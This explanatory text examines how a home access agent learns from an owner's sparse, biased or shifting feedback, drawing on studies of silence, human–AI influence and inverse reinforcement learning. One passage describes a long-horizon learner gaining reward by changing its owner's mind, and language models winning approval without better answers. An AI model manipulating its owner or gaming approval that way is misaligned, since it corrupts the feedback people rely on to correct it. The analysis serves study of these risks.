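The home access agent starts with little or no knowledge of its task, so it has almost no way to tell when its owner's marks are wrong. A coding agent built on a language model starts with more knowledge, and may know that a command would erase a disk even if its owner usually approves such commands. But neither agent can work out from general knowledge whether this family wants the grandmother to come in after dark.

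## What if the owner stays silent, or the agent influences the owner?

An agent can learn what its owner usually decides only if the owner keeps giving feedback, and most people will not mark every line of a log every evening. Karimi and colleagues expect owners to respond mainly when they disagree, so their home access system counts a missing mark as agreement. That works if owners report wrongly granted and wrongly denied access equally often. If they overlook one kind of mistake more than the other, the agent learns to make that mistake.

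### Counting silence as agreement

The *reporting rate* is the probability that an owner who disagrees with a decision says so. With all four weights in the reward formula at 1, let a now stand for the reporting rate for wrong permits and b for the rate for wrong denials, where "wrong" means that the owner would have decided otherwise. Suppose the owner would permit a certain kind of request with probability p. A permit earns −1 only if the owner disagrees and says so, which happens with probability a(1 − p), and +1 the rest of the time. The average rewards are:

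permit: 1 − 2a(1 − p)

deny: 1 − 2bp

Permitting earns more when:

p > a / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for an owner who marks everything. Low but equal rates only slow the agent's learning, because most decisions earn +1 whether the owner liked them or not. But if the owner reports one in ten wrong permits and nine in ten wrong denials, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the agent permits anything the owner would allow more than one time in ten.

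Suppose the owner would let a neighbour into the garage on two requests out of ten. With those reporting rates, permitting earns 0.84 on average and denying earns 0.64, so the agent always permits. This goes against the owner's wishes on 80% of requests, but the owner reports an error on only 8% of requests, which meets the 15% loss threshold that Karimi and colleagues suggest. An agent that always denied would go against the owner's wishes on only 20% of requests, but it would fail the threshold because its recorded loss would be 18%.

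Wrong denials are probably easier to notice than wrong permits, because a person who is locked out has a good reason to phone the owner. A person wrongly let in got what they asked for and won't complain, so the owner finds out only by reading the log or noticing that a bicycle is gone. A busy owner may stop reading the log, but people who are locked out will still phone. The opposite can also happen. If the lock sends an alert when it opens but not when it refuses, the owner may catch most wrong permits and few wrong denials. If the two rates were swapped in this way, the agent would permit only what the owner allows more than nine times in ten.

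A bigger penalty for wrong permits has less effect than it should, because the agent receives it only when the owner reports a wrong permit. With a penalty of 5 and the other weights at 1, the threshold is 0.75 for an owner who reports everything but 0.25 for this owner. Bringing this owner's threshold back to 0.5 would take a penalty of 17. Raising the reward for an agreed denial to 5 has a much stronger effect. It puts the threshold at 0.75 even with these reporting rates, because the agent receives that reward whenever the owner doesn't object to a denial.

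If the weights are equal, an owner who never marks anything teaches the agent nothing. Both answers always earn +1, so the agent has no reason to change its initial answers, and its recorded loss is zero. If agreed denials earn +5, the agent learns to refuse everybody. Karimi and colleagues could not have seen either effect in their tests, because their logs contained a decision for every request.

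### What silence means to different people

Silence can also mean disapproval. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) points out that an agent that gets +1 for praise and −1 for punishment has no obvious way to interpret a 0. It might keep doing the same thing, since 0 is better than −1, or try something else that could get +1. The right response depends on how the person gives feedback. Someone who trains a dog with treats alone withholds the treat when the dog gets it wrong, while a manager who comments only on mistakes says nothing when the work is fine.

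Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people give feedback by asking them to train a cartoon dog to chase rats off a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, the dog ran to one of the four sides, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. Some of the paid participants trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether the person usually responded to correct actions and whether they usually responded to incorrect ones.

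| Habit | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

The home access system assumes the owner is punishment-focused, a habit that appeared in only 10 of these 746 sessions. It would fail completely with a strictly reward-focused owner, because praise and silence would both earn the agent +1. But training a cartoon dog in real time differs greatly from checking a log at the end of the day, when marking only the mistakes saves a lot of work. The researchers also recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. The figures are good evidence that people differ in what they mean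 by silence, but they don't reliably show how a household would behave.

An agent can allow for these differences by treating silence as evidence. In the researchers' model, a trainer first judges whether an action was correct, with some chance of error, and then decides whether to respond. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of the actions they think are correct and 90% of those they think are wrong, and misjudges 5% of actions. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent in both cases, silence carries no information. Griffith and colleagues, whose method also treats marks as evidence, assume that silence is always equally likely in both cases.

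The agent can learn the trainer's habit during training. The I-SABL algorithm uses explicit rewards and punishments to estimate which action is probably right in some situations, then checks how often silence followed right and wrong actions there. It uses those rates to interpret silence elsewhere, and repeats the process until its estimates settle. In a study with 26 volunteers who finished training at least one dog, I-SABL learned the right response to all 12 positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a similar algorithm that ignored silence. Most of these volunteers were reward-focused, so there was plenty of silence to interpret. The gain would probably be smaller with the paid workers, who mostly responded to everything.

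In a simulation, the trainer had one of 192 possible behaviours in mind and responded mainly to mistakes. I-SABL needed about 15 explicit responses to identify the behaviour, while the algorithm that ignored silence needed 37. But an algorithm that took silence as approval failed to learn the behaviour in most runs when the trainer meant silence as disapproval.

A household agent would need a more detailed model. I-SABL estimates a single rate of silence for all wrong actions, so it would miss the difference between wrong permits and wrong denials. It also assumes the trainer saw what happened. An owner who hasn't opened the log has expressed no opinion about its contents. To account for this, the agent would need to record which entries the owner had viewed.

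### When feedback depends on past behaviour

Some trainers in these studies changed their habits as the dog improved. One rewarded every correct response at first but only some later, so the trainer's silence stopped meaning disapproval.

Even explicit feedback can change in meaning. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain green squares. The researchers told each worker that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

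The first step of that third round was the same for everyone, but people whose dog had been bad rated it +9.8 on average, those whose dog had been good rated it −10.8, and those whose dog had been alright all along rated it −18.3. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, and ratings varied a lot within each group. On average, people seem to have judged the step by whether it improved on what the dog usually did.

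An agreement reward assumes that the owner's mark depends only on the case and the decision. If owners also consider whether the agent has improved, an agent that averages old and new marks will mix different standards. After a week in which the agent let in every courier, an owner might approve when it admits only those with a parcel. A month later, the same owner might mark that as wrong because they now expect the agent to ask for a name as well. This is less of a problem when the agent can only permit or deny, because there is no middle option for the owner to approve as an improvement and later reject.

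MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as a comment on how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour. On this view, praise for a good habit should fade as the habit becomes established, so COACH leaves the habit unchanged when the owner says nothing. For a well-trained agent, this has much the same effect as counting silence as agreement.

### Accepting what the agent proposes

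Owners see the agent's answer in the log before they give their own, and some will go along with it, as many people did when Wu and colleagues' assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary. Until now, we have assumed that owners have their own opinion, whether or not they express it.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures and planted several kinds of error. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column, and only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which figures counted.

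If a home agent made a mistake of that last kind in 20% of its decisions, an owner this observant would report about 6% of all decisions as wrong. The agent would look reliable because its mistakes were hard to see. For example, it might let in someone carrying the babysitter's phone on the babysitter's day off, and the log entry would look normal.

Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and missed more errors, presumably because accepting was less work. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference.

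Seeing the AI get its first three answers wrong did not make people noticeably more suspicious of the next seven. In the dog experiment, by contrast, past behaviour changed people's ratings. The emissions figures had objectively right answers that people could check against the table, whereas the dog's trainers had to decide for themselves how good was good enough. Household permissions include both questions with a checkable answer and questions of judgement.

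### Requests that nobody makes again

The agent's decisions also affect which cases the owner judges. If people stop making requests that the agent refuses, the owner has no new refusals to object to.

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses to let the babysitter take the children to the park, and the babysitter gives up after three attempts. If the owner reports 30% of wrong denials, the chance that all three go unreported is 0.7³, or 34%. In about a third of such households, the agent would keep refusing something the owner would allow, and it would have no reason to change because the requests would have stopped. The refusals might even look correct because no one complained.

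Each wrong permit is easier to miss, but it is also more likely to come up again, because a person who gets in has good reason to return. The owner therefore has more chances to catch it. Even if the owner reports only one wrong permit in ten, the chance of at least one report over 22 visits is 90%.

An agent can explore by occasionally permitting a request at random, but only if it receives requests, so it can't explore this way for a babysitter who has stopped asking. An agent that consults its owner only when its confidence is low has a related problem, because its confidence in a preference may stay high after the preference has changed.

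When the owner refuses, neither the owner nor the agent also finds out what would have happened if the agent had opened the door. An owner who has never let the plumber in while away from home cannot learn that the plumber is trustworthy. The owner and the agent may then agree about the plumber even though neither has any evidence.

### Owners who take on the agent's bias

An agent could also change what its owner thinks is right. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in three stages.

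1. Fifty people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They did this 100 times. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.
3. Fifty new people judged groups of faces alone, then did so with the network. Each time, they gave their own answer first, saw the network's, and could change theirs.

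The new people began with almost no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with the network, they gave a first answer for each group before seeing the network's, and 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad". That share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so they were evidently learning the network's bias and not just copying individual answers.

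The network exaggerated the original bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. An agreement reward also teaches an agent to give the most common answer, so an agent can end up always making a choice that its owner only slightly favors.

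Another group saw answers from human participants instead of the network, and its bias did not grow significantly. These people changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who disagreed with the network. Both the network's more biased answers and people's belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have mattered, because people became somewhat biased when the researchers described the network as a person, and also when they described people's answers as an AI's.

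The influence can be beneficial. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After practice with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An agent that has averaged out its owner's slips might therefore make the owner more reliable too. With an algorithm that greatly overestimated the percentage, people's estimates drifted upwards. They thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the effects were about equally large.

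The three-stage experiment ran the loop only once, and the network influenced different people from those it had learned from, so it did not show that one owner and one agent would keep pushing each other further. If the effect carries over to households, the weights in the reward formula could also shape the owner's views. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent refuses requests that the owner permits seven times in ten, and the owner might gradually come to see those refusals as normal. The effect may well be weaker in households, because families probably have firmer views about their own front door than about strangers' faces seen for half a second.

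Glickman and Sharot repeated the dots experiment with new participants and found the same effects. Other researchers have found supporting evidence using different tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them correctly except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always got wrong. Students who knew nothing about its accuracy misjudged 29% of those samples while it was advising them, and 19% after the researchers had switched it off. They misjudged only 3% of the equally difficult samples with 60% dark cells, so the AI's wrong advice apparently still influenced them after it stopped.

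Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer mistakes on the misleading samples than uninformed students did. Their error rate was 13% with the AI and 7% without it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted trials. The uninformed students later estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately, so they had noticed that it made mistakes and still followed some of its wrong recommendations.

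*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that recommendations biased towards or against gender stereotypes shifted people's decisions in the same direction. A second experiment with groups twice as large confirmed the result. People made these decisions with the recommendations available, so the results don't show a lasting change of mind.

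This whole area of research warrants caution. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, complains that few of its experiments are preregistered (with the analysis plan published in advance) and that fewer than 10% of the papers Collins had read had openly available data. Collins recommends changing one's mind only slightly until independent, preregistered replications agree. Beck and colleagues preregistered their study, and Vicente and Matute preregistered their experiment with 175 students, but neither directly repeats the three-stage experiment.

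An agent can influence its owner this way without aiming to. A contextual bandit treats each request separately, so it gains nothing from making its owner easier to predict later, but a learner that maximised its reward over months would gain a lot. If an owner permits 53% of a certain kind of request, the best average reward the agent can earn is 0.06, which rises to 0.8 if the owner comes to permit 90%. Such a learner could increase its reward by changing the owner's mind, much as language models trained on people's approval can learn to win approval without giving better answers.

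### Trusting an agent one helped to build

Involving owners in building the agent might help protect them, because they could correct it when it misrepresented them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried this with 12 people in the United Kingdom. Each answered a survey about their home, values and attitudes, and a language model used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview, they corrected the description, compared the agent's answers to questions about household energy with their own, and had it revised where the two differed. Later, they and their agents separately answered a new set of questions.

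Ten of the 12 owners strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But in the new answers, some agents took the same side as their owner every time and others almost never did. The agents resembled each other more than their owners did, and they never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. When the question was whether to slow car charging at times of low renewable generation, every agent that took the opposite side from its owner supported the idea. No owner could have seen this pattern from their own agent's answers alone.

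Fell suggests that taking part led people to trust the agents more than was warranted. The interviews tested each agent on only a few questions and usually ended with an answer the person liked. People may also have wanted the agent to succeed because they had helped to make it, or recognised themselves in flattering general statements that would fit almost anyone. The study had no comparison group of people who received a ready-made agent, so it can't show that participation caused the trust. The questions were also unfamiliar, and people might have answered them differently on another day even without an agent.

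Some participants preferred the agent's answer and changed their own to match. A reward for agreement would be the same whether the agent moved towards the owner or the owner towards the agent, and it is not always clear which of these is a mistake. One person who had opposed automatic control of appliances realised, after reading the agent's answer, that they really objected to control by an outside company. The agent had probably helped this person understand their own view. Another had supported cheaper energy for poorer households only if they used it at certain times, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it can be for such households to change their routines, and the participant said it captured everything they wanted.

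## Can the agent tell a mistake from a preference?

An agent that sees only its owner's decisions cannot tell a mistake from an unusual preference, however many decisions it sees. It also needs evidence or an assumption about how the owner decides. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to book a flight but withhold the passport number that the booking requires. The traveller may have misunderstood what the airline needs, or may not want an assistant to have the number.

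In the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, participants withheld passport information 54% of the time. The researchers scored withholding necessary data as an error, but they suggest that many of these refusals were deliberate, because people who withheld sensitive data often had strong privacy concerns. Of the participants who withheld a social security number, 37% had named finance as a privacy concern. That figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent one for participants who shared the number.

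The researchers also asked people which data each task needed, and the answers give a better clue to whether a refusal was a mistake or a preference. When people correctly thought data was necessary, they still withheld it 11% of the time. Most of these refusals look like preferences, since the person knew the task required the data. When people wrongly thought necessary data was unnecessary, they withheld it 33% of the time, and misunderstanding probably explains much of the difference. An agent that saw only the decisions could not have told the two groups apart.

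### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot show whether an action reflects a mistake or a preference. It models a person as a goal and a *planner*. The goal gives each possible action a value, which is higher the more the person wants that action. The planner is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including the person's skill, habits and biases.

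Suppose an owner lets the grandmother in by day and refuses her after dark. The owner may want exactly that and be deciding competently, or may want her in at all hours but get nervous in the evening. These two kinds of owner would produce the same log no matter how long the agent kept it, yet the agent should keep the door shut in the evening for the first and open it for the second.

Stranger explanations fit the log too. In the table, refusing the grandmother always has a value of 0.

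| Owner | Value of admitting her by day | Value of admitting her after dark | How the owner decides | What serves the goal after dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | +1 | −1 | Picks the better answer | Refusing her |
| Nervous | +1 | +1 | Picks the better answer by day, refuses after dark | Admitting her |
| Perverse | −1 | +1 | Always picks the worse answer | Admitting her |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Admits her by day and refuses after dark, out of habit | Either |

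The general proof is that, for any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour. A record of behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal, even if it covers every situation the person could face. The perverse owner can also be constructed in general, by reversing every value in the goal and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever the goal favours. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same.

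As a result, the agent could serve the owner very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result which implies that, whatever the agent does, there is some goal under which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible agent could. If the owner's behaviour cannot rule out any goal, the owner might have that one.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and goal. Their argument then runs as follows:

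1. Anyone who has a planner and a goal that fit can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. No explanation that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd explanations add almost nothing to the behaviour. The indifferent owner is one. Another gives the owner a value of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the highest value. A third reverses both halves of the second.
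3. These absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A realistic explanation has to contain more detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can affect how much the person will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include facts like these.
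5. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the realistic one.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't let the agent distinguish a realistic explanation of the owner's decisions from one that reverses both the planner and the goal, because the reversal adds only a few characters to the program.

The fourth step is weaker than the others. Nobody has a formal definition of a realistic explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step from examples and present it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the realistic explanation was very short, but only if they already knew that explanation.

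Using an agreement reward comes close to assuming the second absurd explanation in the list, because an agent that maximises this reward cannot represent an owner who usually gives an answer they would regret.

### What can rule explanations out

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. The proof applies to people as much as to machines, yet people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and an agent could start with some of them. If it assumes that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, it can dismiss the possibility that its owner is perverse.

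The deliberate and nervous owners are harder to tell apart because both are believable. Suppose the agent initially considers the nervous explanation four times as likely as the deliberate one, since few people want to shut their own mother out at night. Each evening refusal is equally likely under both explanations, so after a hundred refusals the odds are still four to one. The initial assumption therefore determines what the agent does, and the agent can't use the log to correct it if it is wrong.

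What the owner says can change those odds. This owner told the babysitter to let the grandmother in whenever she visits, which counts heavily against the refusal being deliberate. An instruction is just more behaviour, and a perverse owner might say the opposite of what they want, so the agent still has to assume that people generally mean what they say. That is much easier to accept than the assumption that every mark in the log is right. Instructions can also be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values depended on the order of the questions. The owner may also have given the instruction at lunchtime without imagining a knock at eleven at night, in which case the refusal may be the better guide to what they want.

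Evidence of how the owner reached a decision may help as well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, whom she might want to beat or to flatter by letting him win. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may have calculated the odds from the cards, in which case she expects to win and wants the money. Or she may have judged by Bob's confidence, in which case she expects to lose and wants to please him. The agent can't tell which goal she has without knowing how she reasoned.

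A home access system can't observe an owner's reasoning, but it could record how long the owner looked at each log entry before marking it. A mark made in half a second probably involved little thought. A slow mark isn't necessarily reliable, though, because people also hesitate over hard cases.

The agent doesn't always need the right explanation. The deliberate and nervous owners both want the grandmother in during the day, so an agent that confuses them does no harm until the evening. It could ask only when believable explanations call for different answers.

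### Assuming that people usually choose the better option

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do, assumes either that people always choose the best option or that they choose better options more often. The usual formula for the second assumption is:

P(a) ∝ exp(b × value(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses action a, and b measures how reliably they choose well. If b is 0, they choose at random. If b is very large, they almost always choose the best action. When there are only two answers and v is the value of permitting minus the value of refusing, the formula becomes:

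P(permit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × v))

In this *noisy-choice model*, people sensibly make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This suits the kidney experiments, where people departed from their usual answers at most 1% of the time on easy pairs and about 13% of the time on close ones. Those rates correspond to b × v values of at least 4.6 and about 1.9, so in the model the easy choices have at least 2.4 times as much at stake.

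A single b can describe an owner who slips at random, but not one who is biased. Suppose the owner admits the grandmother on 90% of daytime visits and 40% of evening visits. Solving the formula for b × v gives:

by day: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2

after dark: ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

These are also the values of v if b is 1, and both double if b is 0.5. No positive b can make the evening value positive, so with any positive b the agent will conclude that the owner would rather keep her out after dark. A negative b would reverse the sign of both the evening value and the daytime value. To describe the nervous owner, the agent needs a positive b by day and a negative one after dark, and it can't learn this from the log.

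Such models are wrong about people, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as well known. The paper examines exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how much the inferred goal can differ from the true one when the model is wrong, and argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

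In the lock example, the harm depends on what kind of error the agent makes about b. If the agent assumes that b is 1 when it is really 0.5, it halves every value but still gives the right answer to each request. This error becomes harmful only when the agent weighs those values against something it measures separately, such as the cost of a burglary. But if the agent gets the sign of b wrong for evening visits, it will refuse the grandmother every time.

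### Temptation and considered choices

One alternative is to build particular human failings into the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation. They point out that a model can accurately predict that a smoker will smoke every day and still fail to infer that the smoker wants to quit.

Their account of temptation uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1 and a person can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The $100 is worth 100 to them now and the $110 only 55, so they take the $100. If both options are 30 days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers the $110. Once those 30 days have passed, they switch to the $100, although only the date has changed.

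Evans and colleagues applied this to people walking across a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in there instead. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model without temptation can explain these routes only as random error, while the new model can infer that both women would rather eat at the café.

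In one test, an imaginary person chose the donut shop on two trips and the café on one, after taking the long way round. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. That is close to an even split, though Evans and colleagues count it as support for the model. The results show that people don't simply assume that somebody wants whatever they choose most often. But the test can't establish that the model was right, because the person was imaginary and the researchers judged the model against people's guesses.

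Beth's route is informative because it shows her guarding against her own later choice. A mark in a log doesn't show this kind of precaution, but an owner can take one by setting a rule in advance. If the owner tells the agent at noon to admit the grandmother that evening without asking, they probably expect to be nervous by then and don't want that to affect the decision. If the owner's evening marks conflict with the rule, the agent has good reason to follow the rule.

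Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan make a related argument about online media in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a person may keep scrolling on impulse when, on reflection, they would rather stop, and the platform can observe only how much they consume. Consumption may therefore rise because the content has improved or just because it has become harder to resist. Similarly, an owner may approve more of a coding agent's requests because the requests have improved or just because they have become harder to refuse.

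### Learning the bias from data

People have far more biases than anyone has written into a model, and building in the wrong one can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that attributed the behaviour to a love of short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

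Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof meant that they had to assume something about it, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions. The first was that the person is close to optimal. The second was that the program already knows what the person wants in some tasks, so it can learn the person's biases there and allow for them elsewhere.

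In the tests, 12 simulated people walked around small grids with rewards in some squares. Some people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of the 12 also made random errors. A program watched each one, inferred where the rewards were, and then planned its own route. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward those routes earned on average.

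| What the program assumed about the person | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always makes the best move | 67.0% |
| Makes better moves more often | 79.7% |
| Has a bias it can learn from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Has a bias it can learn, and is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Has a bias it can learn, with no assumption of competence | 2.6% |

The last program predicted people's moves best. When it watched the person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of that person's moves on new grids, while no other program in the table exceeded 64%. Yet it earned almost none of the reward, because the planner and the goal it had found were both wrong, even though the two together fitted the behaviour.

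Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed. Learning a person's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but it required a neural network that could only approximate good planning. When the person planned perfectly, a program with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the programs that learned the bias. The exact program assumed that everyone acts optimally, and the harm this did when it was wrong depended on the kind of fault. With the five people who were biased but made no random errors, the program still earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, because they usually reached the best square in the end and the program only had to identify that square. With a person who had no bias but made random errors, it earned 8.7%, presumably because it treated every error as intended.

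A household agent could learn an owner's bias from cases where it knows the owner's goal. If the owner has said that the grandmother is always welcome, the agent can compare that instruction with the owner's marks and learn that this owner refuses too often after dark. It could then give less weight to the evening refusals of an uncle, about whom the owner has said nothing. This works only if the owner's nerves affect decisions about both visitors in the same way. If the owner has a good reason to keep the uncle out at night, the agent will mistake it for a bias.

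### When irrational behaviour is more informative

A bias can even make a person's goal easier to infer, if the agent knows about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver stuck behind a slower car. A rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed, because overtaking wouldn't pay off. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care about speed and stays put if they don't, so the agent can infer which is true from what they do.

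Chan and colleagues simulated people with different biases in small random environments. Each person had one of 64 possible goals, and a program that was given the person's exact bias tried to work out the goal. Every kind of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one level that made the goal easier to identify than perfectly rational behaviour did. Extreme biases often made the goal harder to identify.

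The benefit depends on having the right model of the person. When the program assumed that a biased person made only random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was better than assuming random error. This is encouraging, because an agent is more likely to know that its owner gets nervous after dark than to know exactly how nervous. But all the people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues point out that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

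### Owners who are still learning

The models so far assume that the owner already knows what is good for them. New parents may refuse every outing in a babysitter's first week and allow most a month later, once they have seen how the outings go. Their early refusals were neither slips nor lasting preferences.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person. It considers two kinds of learner, and its results are purely theoretical.

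The first kind is a *no-regret* learner, whose choices become, on average, as good as always making the best choice. An observer can work out which option this person likes best, but not how much they like the others. Someone who picks a thriller every night could dislike all other films or like them just as much. The second kind follows the noisy-choice model and gradually discovers the true value of each option. This person still sometimes chooses the less attractive options, and how often they choose each one depends on how much they value it, so an observer who tracks these frequencies gets closer to the true values over time.

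An agent can often make good decisions knowing only which option is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who copies a no-regret learner's previous choice does almost as well in total as the learner. The observer in effect assumes that the learner wants only what they last chose, which describes their preferences poorly but leads to good decisions as long as the options stay the same. If the favourite option disappears, the observer has no basis for choosing another.

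Both kinds of learner eventually choose well. An owner with a lasting bias does not, so waiting for them to learn won't help.

### Owners who doubt the agent

An owner may also refuse because they don't trust the agent. Suppose the lock failed to close properly last week, and the owner now marks every late opening as wrong. The owner doesn't mind the babysitter going out, but the agent will wrongly conclude that they do.

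In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether beliefs of this kind affect people's judgements. Some participants first watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules, others watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crashes showed a stronger preference for the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

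The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because many failed an attention check, and it used only the answers they were extremely confident about. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an agent can change people's feedback, but weak evidence of how much they change it.

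A preference for caution may be right if the agent is unreliable. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with dangerous squares, using feedback based on an assumed rate of random moves. When the agent always moved as intended, its average score was 7.92 with feedback based on that assumption and 3.47 with feedback based on half of its moves being random. When half of its moves were random, the accurate assumption gave a slightly better score (−7.36 against −8.45). But when 10% of its moves were random, feedback based on no random moves gave the best result.

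In the household, then, a refusal can become outdated when the lock improves. If the agent records the refusal as a fact about the babysitter, it will keep refusing after the owner's reason no longer applies.

### Trusting some decisions less than others

Since one fixed b can't represent a bias, an agent could lower b for decisions that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried this with a language model that learned from people's choices between two answers. A second language model, the judge, estimated the probability D that a bias had influenced each choice. The training then used:

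b = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (t − D)))

Here t is the level of suspicion at which b falls to a half, and s sets how sharply it falls. If s is 10 and t is 0.5, b is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8. Three suspicious choices together then have less influence than one that looks sound, so the majority no longer decides.

The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known biases. One well-known example describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. In the training data, simulated people preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

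With a fixed b, the trained model was right about 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. Changing the fixed value made no real difference, as we would expect from the formula for the grandmother. When b varied with the judge's suspicions, the model was right 67.6% of the time, and still 53.5% of the time when biased choices outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

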